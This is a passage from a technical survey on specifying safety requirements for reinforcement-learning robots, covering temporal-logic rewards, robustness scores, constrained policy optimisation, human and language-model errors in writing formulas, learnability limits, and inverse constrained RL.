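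Bozkurt and colleagues used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999 in their 2019 experiments. In the first task, a robot on a 20-square grid had to settle in a safe square without ever entering an unsafe one. It moved as intended 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot avoided the shortest route, which had a 20% chance of taking it through an unsafe square, and used a longer one that reached safety with probability 1. In the second task, a robot learned to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to call an adult only if the baby woke up. The experiments did not compare the method with a hand-written reward or cost, so they don't measure how much design work it saves.

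### Rewards for progress

An agent rewarded only for acceptances learns nothing until it happens to complete a whole round. One remedy is to reward each step of the automaton towards acceptance, but *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) shows that this can also favour a policy that fails.

In one example, a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, within 25 steps and without touching a yellow one. It receives a reward of 1 for each of the two flags, with a discount factor of 0.9. One policy reaches a nearby blue flag in 10 steps but then has no time to reach the orange one. Another collects the orange flag at step 16 and a different blue flag at step 20. The first policy fails the task but has the higher return, 0.9^9, or about 0.39, compared with 0.9^15 + 0.9^19, or about 0.34, for the policy that succeeds.

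Adding a penalty for steps without progress makes the problem worse. Of the three policies compared, the one with the highest return then drives straight to the yellow flag, which ends the episode and stops the penalties. Its return is −0.69, compared with −1.15 for the policy that collects one flag and −1.33 for the one that completes the task.

Kwon and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. If the agent rarely completes the task, the algorithm increases the distance to acceptance from the stages where the agent gets stuck, so getting past them earns more. If it adds 100 to the distance from both one-flag states and from the start, reaching the second flag earns a reward of 101. The successful policy's return from progress rewards then rises to about 13.8, while the other policy's stays at 0.39. The designer has to choose how much to add, how often to check and which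 success rate counts as too low.

### A graded score for a trajectory

Robustness measures how far a trajectory is from violating or satisfying a formula. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, define it for trajectories of finite length. Each basic statement compares a measurement with a limit, and its score is the margin. If the robot must be within 0.2 m of its goal and is 0.1 m away, the margin is 0.1. If it is 2 m away, the margin is −1.8. The score of a longer formula follows from a few rules:

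| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| not p | Score of p with the sign reversed |
| p and q | Lower of the two scores |
| p or q | Higher of the two scores |
| always p | Lowest score of p at any step |
| eventually p | Highest score of p at any step |

Suppose the robot must eventually come within 0.2 m of its goal and always stay more than 0.5 m from a hazard. Over three steps, its distance from the goal is 2, 1 and 0.1 m, and its distance from the hazard is 1.5, 0.8 and 1.2 m. The score for the goal is max(−1.8, −0.8, 0.1) = 0.1, and the score for the hazard is min(1.0, 0.3, 0.7) = 0.3. The score for the whole formula is the lower of these, 0.1. A positive score means the trajectory satisfies the formula.

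This calculation has no weights, but the units have a similar effect. If a program measures the distance to the goal in centimetres and the distance to the hazard in metres, the two scores become 10 and 0.3. The hazard score then determines the total, and the agent gains nothing by moving closer to the centre of the goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one part of a formula can dominate if its scores change on a different scale, and normalised the scores by hand.

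In 2016, Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-made rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. One reward gave fixed amounts for reaching goals and hitting obstacles. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights tuned by grid search. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, the weighted sum did about as well as robustness. When it had to visit three goals in order and avoid three obstacles, robustness did much better, and the reward with fixed amounts failed to produce a useful policy. They measured success by robustness itself, which favours the agent trained on it.

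A test on a physical robot is more convincing. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the table or the toaster, keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, and then open it. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 trials. With the hand-made reward, a sum of three terms with manually tuned weights, the robot never learned when to open its gripper. Li and colleagues considered an exhaustive search for weights infeasible on a physical robot. Better weights might have worked, but a designer with the same robot would have had the same difficulty finding them.

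Many algorithms need a reward that changes smoothly, whereas the highest and lowest scores can switch abruptly from one part of the formula to another. In *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) replace them with smooth approximations. The maximum of several scores x₁, …, xₙ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i},$$

which overstates the true maximum by at most log(n)/β. As a result, a trajectory that just fails may receive a positive score. If a robot misses its goal by 0.01 m at both of two steps and β is 10, the smooth score is about 0.06. A larger β reduces the error but makes the function less smooth.

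### A score at every step

With robustness, the agent gets one number at the end of an episode and can't tell from it which actions were good. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) instead build monitors that update the score after every step. The monitors give each event a value between 0 and 1 and store running minimums and maximums.

In CartPole, for example, a pole that leans by 0.02 radians has a balance of 0.90, and one that leans by 0.05 radians has a balance of 0.76. The score for "always balanced" is the lowest balance so far, so it stays at 0.76 when the pole straightens. If the pole leans by more than 0.209 radians, the agent violates the requirement and receives no more positive rewards in that episode.

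They compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and with the environments' original rewards on 12 standard tasks. The table shows average task completion over all of training for six of those tasks.

| Task | Original reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
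| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false one on every task but Frozen Lake, a small grid, out of 12. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance to the goal can mislead the agent on a grid because it ignores obstacles. But the original reward did better than both monitors on 9 of the 12 tasks, perhaps partly because some original rewards use information that the agent can't observe and the monitors didn't have. The experiments therefore support using graded labels rather than true-or-false ones, but not replacing a good hand-made reward with a formula.

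With graded monitors, the designer must also choose several numbers. In CartPole, the requirement to stay balanced has a weight of 4 and the one to reach a target position has a weight of 2. The designer must also decide how quickly each value falls from 1 to 0, which is much like writing a graded cost.

### Writing the labels as formulas

Even with true-or-false labels, someone has to write the labelling function. A short formula may refer to "the robot has the right parcel", but a programmer must then write code that checks the robot's position, looks up the parcel's number and reads its weight. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let the designer put these conditions directly into the formula:

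$$(x-x_0)^2 + (y-y_0)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; \text{id} = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; \text{weight} < 10$$

At every step, a solver, a general program for checking such statements, determines whether the condition is true. The algorithm then treats the condition as a single named event and builds the automaton as before. To keep the checks manageable, Olivieri and colleagues don't allow a condition to compare a variable with its own value at the next step. The formula can still require one condition to follow another.

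This saves programming when a designer wants one robot to do many tasks, because each new task requires only a new formula. The designer still has to choose the radius r and make sure the robot can measure its position and the parcel's weight accurately.

Rewards remain rare with this method, so Olivieri and colleagues generate artificial experience from each recorded episode. They first replay the episode as if the automaton had been in each of its other states. They then relabel each version as if the point it reached had been the goal, which lets the agent learn from failures. They compared both techniques, separately and together, with ordinary training in four tasks with a simulated car in a car park, over 20 runs each. The combination was always the best method or close to it, and it was the only one to learn the hardest task. They didn't compare the formulas with hand-written costs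 or measure how long either took to write.

### A formula as a constraint

An efficient patrol and a wasteful one can both satisfy a formula that specifies only what the robot must do. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines a formula with an ordinary reward. The agent must find the policy with the highest return among those most likely to satisfy the formula.

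This gives the formula absolute priority, unlike a threshold in a CMDP. The agent must prefer a 1,000-step route that satisfies the formula with a probability of 99.9% to a 20-step route that satisfies it with a probability of 99.8%. A designer who would accept the small extra risk needs a different formulation.

To train the agent, Shah and colleagues add the two objectives together, with a weight λ on the formula's score. This score discounts only at acceptances. They prove that the agent will satisfy the formula with near-maximal probability if

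$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step and ε is a lower bound on how far the formula's score drops for any policy outside the best group. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. Designers usually don't know ε, so in practice Shah and colleagues treat λ as a number to tune.

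Acceptances are rare here too, and the agent can ignore the formula to pursue an ordinary reward that is easier to earn. CyclER therefore rewards progress through the automaton. In one task, the agent must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region and avoid a blue one. The automaton has several paths to acceptance, including one that requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at once, which is impossible because they don't overlap. Once the agent reaches acceptance or the episode ends, CyclER calculates the reward for each path and uses the highest. If the agent has visited red and then green, the path with three separate visits gives it 2/3, while the impossible path gives it only 1/2 for reaching red.

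The experiments, published in 2024, used this task and two simulated-robot tasks. In Zones, the robot had to keep visiting four regions. In Buttons, it had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The table shows the average number of acceptances per run.

| Training reward for the formula | Coloured regions | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Acceptances only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
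| Acceptances only, without the ordinary reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Robustness, as defined in 2016 | Not tested | 0 | 0 |

CyclER was the only method to complete the tasks consistently, although two or three acceptances in a run don't prove that the robot would continue forever. In Zones, the ordinary reward included a small penalty for entering hazards, and the CyclER agent's return was −27.8, compared with −3.8 for the agent that earned a formula reward only for acceptances. A designer who wants the robot to avoid hazards while it patrols should include that requirement in the formula, since the formula takes priority over the reward.

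The scoring rules suggest why robustness failed here but not in the toaster experiment. At the last step of an episode, "eventually A" can refer only to that step, so the score for "always eventually A" depends only on how close the robot is to A at the end. The same is true of B, and the total is the lower of the two scores. So in the corridor, a robot gets the best score by finishing at M, halfway between the two places, whether or not it has ever visited them. The toaster task has a definite end, so its formula doesn't have this problem.

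Shah and colleagues also varied λ in the task with coloured regions:

| λ | Acceptances per run | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

When λ is 200, the agent ignores the formula, and when λ is 300, it completes two rounds per run. The warehouse robot changed its route just as abruptly when its penalty weight passed 0.30. With the formula, the designer no longer has to weigh one region against another, but must still search for a λ large enough to make the agent follow the formula.

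## Are temporal-logic specifications easier to get right than costs?

A temporal-logic formula has no weights to balance, but the designer still has to write one that means what they intend, and the agent has to be able to learn a policy that satisfies it. Experiments with people suggest that even writing the formula is harder than the compact notation makes it look.

### How often people get formulas wrong

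*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests from 2021 and 2022 on students in an applied logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. Participants translated short formulas into English and short English requirements into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
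| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

All three groups made about twice as many mistakes when writing formulas as when reading them, and a designer has to write them. These error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed many mistakes in an earlier round. But the requirements were short statements about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and most of the researchers who took part worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check computer systems.

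The most common writing mistake was to leave out "always". For the patrol robot, this would mean writing ¬h instead of G ¬h, which requires the robot to avoid the hazard only at the first step. An indicator cost doesn't have this problem, because it applies at every step by default.

Students also misunderstood "until". In 2021, about half of them overlooked that "p until q" requires q to happen at some point. Other mistakes came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light must be on now or later, or that it must start off and then come on. Greenman and colleagues found 19 formulas that were correct for a reasonable reading of the requirement, but not for the intended one.

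Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can catch such mistakes by reading a specification. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical measurements and time limits. They showed 62 people the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for one team's robots. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plan could meet it and still lose.

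On average, the participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants leaned towards "valid". Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a loss. The second mistake is worse for a safety requirement because it lets a faulty specification through.

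Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

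A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), gave some participants more help by asking them to draw example routes before answering. They had to draw three winning routes that met a specification to call it valid, or one losing route that met it to call it invalid. Participants whose routes were checked by a program averaged 67% correct, those whose routes were not checked averaged 66%, and those who drew none averaged 62%. The differences were not significant, and guessing would give 50%. Drawing a few winning routes does not rule out a losing one. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to lose and checking whether the specification would let it.

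Software can help with this search. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which covers driving scenarios from a safety standard, describes a debugger that generates example signals satisfying a formula. If an example looks wrong, the user revises the formula and tries again. The paper reports that this helped even its own authors, who have a background in logic. A designer can check a formula this way before training any agent, whereas the effects of a cost function often become clear only after training.

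None of these studies gave people the same requirement as a formula and as a cost, so they don't show which leads to fewer mistakes. The closest comparison is the experiment in which Booth and colleagues asked experts to write reward functions, but the task was quite different.

### Formulas written by language models

A language model can translate a requirement into a formula so that the designer doesn't have to write it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its method exactly reproduced 94.5% to 96.7% of the reference formulas on three academic benchmarks. These formulas are short and regular, and an earlier method did about as well.

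Results can be much worse with small models. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a 2023 model small enough to run locally. At first, only 10.0% of its formulas were grammatically valid and 7.1% were correct. Adding relevant examples, grammar enforcement and further checks raised these figures to 92.8% and 38.5%. More than half of the valid formulas still had the wrong meaning, which a grammar checker can't detect. The result is a poor guide to what the largest current models can do.

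Grading answers by exact match would reject ¬F h if the reference is G ¬h, although both mean that h never happens. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) instead uses a program to check whether two formulas are logically equivalent, and its test set includes deeply nested formulas. But this check requires a correct reference formula, which a designer with a new requirement doesn't have.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore also asks language models to explain each formula in plain language. This could help a designer who reads English more easily than LTL. But a model that has left out "always" may explain the original requirement instead of its formula, and the designer would then approve the incorrect formula.

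### When a rare event decides everything

Even when a formula is correct, it can be impossible to reliably learn from experience how to satisfy it. Suppose the warehouse robot's formula is F dock ("eventually reach the dock"), and the dock is behind a gate with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the gate with probability p, and each press of the other jams it for good with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which.

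A robot that keeps pressing the right button will eventually reach the dock with probability 1, however small p is. With the wrong button, it never will. If nothing happens in N training presses, the robot can only guess. The probability of this is (1 − p)^N, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time for both possible arrangements of the buttons. To keep the chance of learning the wrong policy at or below δ, the robot therefore needs

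$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

If δ is 5%, this is 22 presses when p is 0.1, 2,302 when p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million when p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of presses chosen in advance is always enough.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses an example of this kind to prove a general result. An algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples exists only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. The limit may depend on the size of the environment and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. In the paper's experiments with existing algorithms, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, the number of samples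 needed rose steeply as p fell.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can give this guarantee for requirements to stay safe forever. Suppose the warehouse robot can park for good in one of two bays. One is always dry, but in the other a pipe has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting at each step, after which the robot stays wet. The robot satisfies G ¬wet with probability 1 in the first bay and 0 in the second, because the pipe will burst eventually. Yet the robot has a 99% chance of spending 10,000 steps in the second bay without seeing the pipe burst.

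With a discounted cost, the difference almost disappears. If each wet step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the cost value is 0 in the dry bay and about 0.01 under the pipe, so both bays meet a threshold of 2. The agent doesn't have to find out about the pipe, because steps far in the future hardly count. For the same reason, small errors in estimated probabilities do little harm with discounted rewards, and algorithms with the guarantee do exist for them. Alur and colleagues note that long-run averages without a discount can be as sensitive to tiny probabilities as formulas are. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring something forever, and a designer who chooses a discounted cost avoids it by accepting a weaker requirement.

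There are several ways to recover a guarantee:

- **A deadline.** The designer can require the robot to reach the dock within 100 presses. If p is one in a million, even the right button then works only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. If p is large enough to matter, the robot is likely to discover the right button in a reasonable number of presses.
- **A known minimum probability.** If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,302 presses are enough in the example. But this assumption would rule out the faulty pipe, so the designer needs a good reason to believe it.
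- **A discounted logic.** A discount factor of 0.99 is mathematically equivalent to a 1% chance at every step that the run ends. "Always stay dry" then means staying dry for 100 steps on average. Yang and colleagues conjecture that several relaxed versions of LTL are learnable in their sense once the designer has fixed the discount factors.

A deadline is usually the best choice when the task has a natural end, as a delivery does. Another option is an algorithm that computes a bound on how far its policy is from the best one, but the bound may be too large to guarantee anything.

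The impossibility results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that an agent will usually fail. In simulation, robots have learned policies from temporal-logic formulas. But a designer can't certify, after a finite amount of training, that an agent will stay safe forever in an unknown environment.

### What each can express

Some requirements are easy to write as formulas but impossible to write as discounted costs. One is GF a, which requires the robot to keep returning to A forever. Suppose a designer has a cost between 0 and 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold d, and that a run has a cost of at most d exactly when it satisfies the formula. Now take a run that visits A five times and then never again. For any number of steps T, another run can copy it for T steps and then keep returning to A. The second run satisfies the formula, so its cost is at most d. The costs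 of the two runs differ by at most

$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty} 0.99^t = 100 \cdot 0.99^T ,$$

which becomes as small as we like when T is large. The first run's cost must therefore also be at most d, although it violates the formula. The argument still holds if the cost depends on everything the robot has done so far, so adding memory doesn't help. Alur and colleagues prove a related limit even for "eventually reach b": no discounted reward leads to the right policy for every possible set of transition probabilities.

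Other requirements are difficult only because the cost has no memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state, and gives algorithms that check whether a particular task can. For example, a robot might have to go through two crossings and keep to the same side at both. Its choice at the first crossing doesn't affect where it goes next, so its return is the sum of what it earns at each crossing. If L and R stand for left and right,

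$$J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL) .$$

If LL and RR were both better than the other two policies, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand sum. So no such reward can make exactly the two acceptable policies optimal. A single cost with a threshold fails for the same reason, because at least one unacceptable policy would also be within the threshold.

Two costs can solve this if the robot's policy is deterministic. The first cost adds 1 for going left at the first crossing and 1 for going right at the second. The second cost adds 1 for going right at the first crossing and 1 for going left at the second. With no discount and a threshold of 1 on each cost, LL and RR are feasible, while LR and RL are not because each reaches 2 on one of the costs. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that several rewards together can characterise any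 chosen set of deterministic policies.

But a robot that tosses a coin at each crossing also has an expected cost of 1 on both, although it changes sides on half its trips. The formula "always left or always right" applies to each trip, so this robot satisfies it only half the time. The designer could also store the first side chosen in the state and use an indicator cost for changing sides, which an automaton does automatically.

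Some limits on what rewards can express matter little in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a counterexample with two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No reward can make one policy better than the other, but a designer would rarely need it to.

Costs can also express things that LTL can't. "Spend at most 2% of the time in water over the long run" is an ordinary limit on an average cost. An automaton with finitely many states can't check it on an endless run, because it would have to track how much allowance the robot has left, which may grow without limit during a long dry period. LTL can express "at most three wet steps", because the automaton needs to count only to four. LTL also can't express a limit on a cost averaged over many runs, because a formula is true or false of each run separately.

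*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways to specify objectives and orders them by what they can express. Temporal-logic formulas and discounted costs can't fully replace each other, as the examples of GF a and the 2% limit show. Designers can combine them, using a formula for the sequence of events and costs for averages.

### Labels, conflicts and units

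The proofs by Yang and colleagues and by Alur and colleagues assume that the labelling function is given. In a real warehouse, the label "wet" may come from a camera and an image classifier. If the camera misses puddles in a dark aisle, the robot can drive through them and still appear to satisfy G ¬wet. An indicator cost that uses the same camera misses the same puddles.

False alarms affect a formula more than a cost. Suppose the camera wrongly reports water on 0.1% of dry steps. With an indicator cost, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate. With G ¬wet, a single false alarm makes the whole run count as a violation, so a robot that stays dry for 1,000 steps still appears to fail in 63% of runs. Without a time limit, every policy would eventually appear to fail, and the agent would have no reason to avoid water. Conversely, a single false report that the robot has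 reached the dock satisfies F dock ("eventually dock"), even if the robot never gets there.

The designer must also decide what should happen when an agent can't satisfy every part of a formula. Suppose the patrol robot can reach B only by passing the hazard, with a 5% chance of slipping into it during the whole patrol. If the robot avoids B, it never enters the hazard but has no chance of satisfying the full formula. If it patrols both places, it has a 95% chance of satisfying it. An agent that maximises this probability will accept the 5% risk, even if the designer would rather give up the visits to B.

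To prevent this, the designer can separate the safety requirement from the patrol and give safety priority, or set a limit on the probability of entering the hazard. If the designer instead adds the probabilities of satisfying each part, the parts need weights, which are as hard to choose as penalty weights.

The scaling of robustness scores, which can let one part of a formula dominate, also matters when requirements conflict. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a shelf and at least 1 m from a wall, but they are only 1.6 m apart. If the robot is x metres from the shelf, its score is

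$$\min\{\,x-1,\;\; 0.6-x\,\} .$$

This is highest at x = 0.8, where the robot is 20 cm too close to both. If the designer multiplies the shelf's margin by 3, perhaps because its contents are fragile, the best position moves to x = 0.9. The robot is then 10 cm too close to the shelf and 30 cm too close to the wall.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so rescaling can't turn a violation into success. With a weighted penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. But when requirements conflict, the scale of each margin determines which requirement the robot violates more, just as a weight would. Two distances at least share a unit, but if one requirement limits speed and the other limits distance, the designer has to decide how large a speed violation counts the same as a one-metre distance violation.

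## Can constraints be learned from demonstrations, preferences or written instructions?

People can often follow a requirement that they can't write down as a cost or a formula. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the distance drivers keep when they merge onto a motorway. This distance can be short in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but it must be longer at high speed or in bad weather. Few drivers could state it as a function, but recordings of their driving contain many examples of it.

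Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover constraints from expert demonstrations. The algorithm receives a reward function and recordings of an expert who respects unknown constraints, then looks for the constraints that make the expert's behaviour most likely.

### What a detour reveals

Suppose a person steers a cart to a dock behind a row of shelves with three gaps. The route through the left gap takes 4 steps, the middle one 6 and the right one 10, and each step reduces the reward by 1 point. On ten recorded trips, the person always uses the middle gap, which would be odd if the left gap were allowed.

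Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that an expert usually picks routes with a high return but sometimes picks a worse one. If F is the set of forbidden cells, an allowed route τ with return R(τ) has the probability

$$P(\tau \mid F) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(F)}, \qquad Z(F) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ avoids } F} e^{R(\tau')},$$

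and a route that enters F has probability 0. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid F) = \frac{1}{Z(F)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\tau_i)} .$$

The returns of the recorded routes don't depend on F, so the best F is the one that makes Z(F) smallest without forbidding a recorded route. In other words, it rules out the routes that the expert would otherwise have been most likely to take. For the cart, the calculation gives:

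| Forbidden gaps | Chance of using the middle gap on one trip | Chance of using it on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | About 6 in 10 billion |
| Right | 11.9% | About 6 in 10 billion |
| Left | 98.2% | 83% |
| Left and right | 100% | 100% |

The last row has the highest likelihood, although the person had little reason to use the right gap anyway. Forbidding everything the expert never did always maximises the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one ban at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the fit hardly improves. They measure the fit by the KL divergence, which here is minus the logarithm of the chance of using the middle gap. Forbidding the left gap lowers it from 2.13 to 0.02. Forbidding the right gap too would lower it by only another 0.02, less than their cut-off of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids only the left gap.

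The result also depends on how carefully the designer assumes the expert chooses. If the designer assumed that each step mattered only a tenth as much to the expert, ten trips in a row through the middle gap would be unlikely even with the left gap closed. Forbidding the right gap would then improve the fit by 0.51, and the algorithm would forbid both the left and right gaps.

In 2019, Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found several forbidden cells, a forbidden action and a forbidden type of terrain. With fewer demonstrations or a lower cut-off, it inferred more false constraints. They also applied it to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but missed part of it, and wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden. They had to learn the reward first, from recordings of people crossing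 the empty room.

The demonstrations must contain no violations. If the person used the left gap once in 1,000 trips, that trip would have a likelihood of 0 under a ban, so the algorithm could never forbid the gap.

### From grid cells to neural networks

Checking every cell is impossible when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network ζ to estimate whether an action in a given state is allowed, with values near 1 for allowed and near 0 for forbidden. The value for a whole trajectory is the product over its steps. The network's parameters θ change in the direction

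$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{expert}}\, g(\tau) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{agent}}\, g(\tau), \qquad \text{where } g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau) .$$

The first term raises ζ where the expert goes, and the second lowers it where the agent goes. The two terms cancel where the expert and the agent go equally often.

The algorithm alternates between this update and ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, with 1 − ζ as the cost and a threshold just above zero. If the expert with the cart always used the right gap, the agent might first try the left gap, and the network would learn to forbid it. The same would happen with the middle gap in the second round, and in the third the agent would use the right gap, as the expert did. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

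In one of the 2021 experiments, an agent that was supposed to drive around a track earned 3 points each time it entered a marked square. Without constraints, it moved back and forth onto one square to collect more points, but it stopped doing so when given constraints learned from an expert that drove around properly. In two other tasks, running backwards was easier for the simulated robots, but the expert never went further back than a certain line. The agents learned not to cross that line and matched the expert's reward, as did agents trained with a variant of GAIL, an established method for imitating experts.

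The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to the same robot with two legs disabled, and to a simple point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle. Only the constraints from their method let the new robots reach expert-level reward. With the constraints from GAIL or a plain classifier, the robots had no violations but earned less than robots trained without constraints, probably because the constraints forbade too much.

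This is good evidence that a learned constraint can be more useful than a copy of one expert's behaviour. But for the point-shaped robot, Anwar and colleagues had to retrain the network on only the position coordinates, because the other inputs described the first robot's body. Someone therefore had to know that the constraint concerned position. The constraint was also a line on the floor, which a designer could have written as an indicator cost in a few minutes.

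### Forbidden or merely unattractive?

Ten trips through the middle gap don't show whether the right gap is forbidden, because the person would rarely use it even if it were allowed. Similarly, in Scobee and Sastry's grid, the algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because that move led away from the goal.

Failing to learn such a ban does little harm while the task stays the same. But if the warehouse moves the dock so that the right gap becomes the shortest route, the robot will start using it, whether or not people are working there. A designer can reduce this risk by recording experts on tasks where the shortest route crosses each area that might be off limits, but this requires some idea of which areas those are.

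A mistake in the reward function can also lead the algorithm to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose the left gap is allowed but has a heavy door that takes as long to open as taking 3 steps. The expert then goes through the middle gap because it's faster, at 6 steps instead of 7. If the reward function leaves out the door, the algorithm will infer that the left gap is forbidden. Many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues note in their survey, so most methods need the reward as an input. The designer therefore has to get the reward exactly right instead of writing the cost.

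### Costs, thresholds and rewards can trade places

The methods described so far learn absolute bans. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) introduces an algorithm that instead learns a cost whose average must stay below a threshold, as in an ordinary CMDP. The algorithm trains an agent under the current cost function, then adjusts the function to raise the cost of the agents trained so far while keeping the expert's cost within the threshold. It repeats these steps until the agent behaves like the expert.

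Demonstrations can't determine the threshold, because multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are allowed. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix the threshold in advance and learn only the cost, which doesn't limit the constraints they can represent as long as the cost can take any value. A learned cost can only be interpreted together with the threshold used to learn it. If the designer fixes a threshold ten times as high, the equivalent cost is also ten times as high, and a network whose output can't exceed 1 may not be able to represent it.

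How the cost is distributed across states can be just as uncertain. Suppose an expert with the original warehouse robot takes the short route on 70% of trips, which uses up the threshold of 2. This behaviour is consistent with a cost of 1 on each of the three wet squares, but also with a cost of about 3.03 on the last wet square and 0 on the other two. The two costs would lead to very different behaviour on a new route that crosses only the first wet square.

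In 2022, Gaurav and colleagues tested how close learned costs came to the true ones for several methods, including that of Anwar and colleagues. The table gives the mean squared error. If the true cost is always 0 or 1, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25.

| Method | Grid A | Grid B | CartPole, move right | CartPole, stay in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL variant | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
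| Anwar and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Gaurav and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Anwar and colleagues' method was hardly better than a constant guess in three of the four tasks. Gaurav and colleagues mostly used its original settings and suggest it may need careful tuning for each constraint. Their own method also has a penalty weight, and they call the choice of that weight crucial. Their proof that the agent ends up behaving like the expert doesn't cover the simplified version they ran.

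On recordings of German motorway traffic, the learned cost depended on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. Their method gave high costs to fewer of the situations the human drivers had been in. No true cost exists for this case, so the test only shows that the learned cost is more consistent with the recordings.

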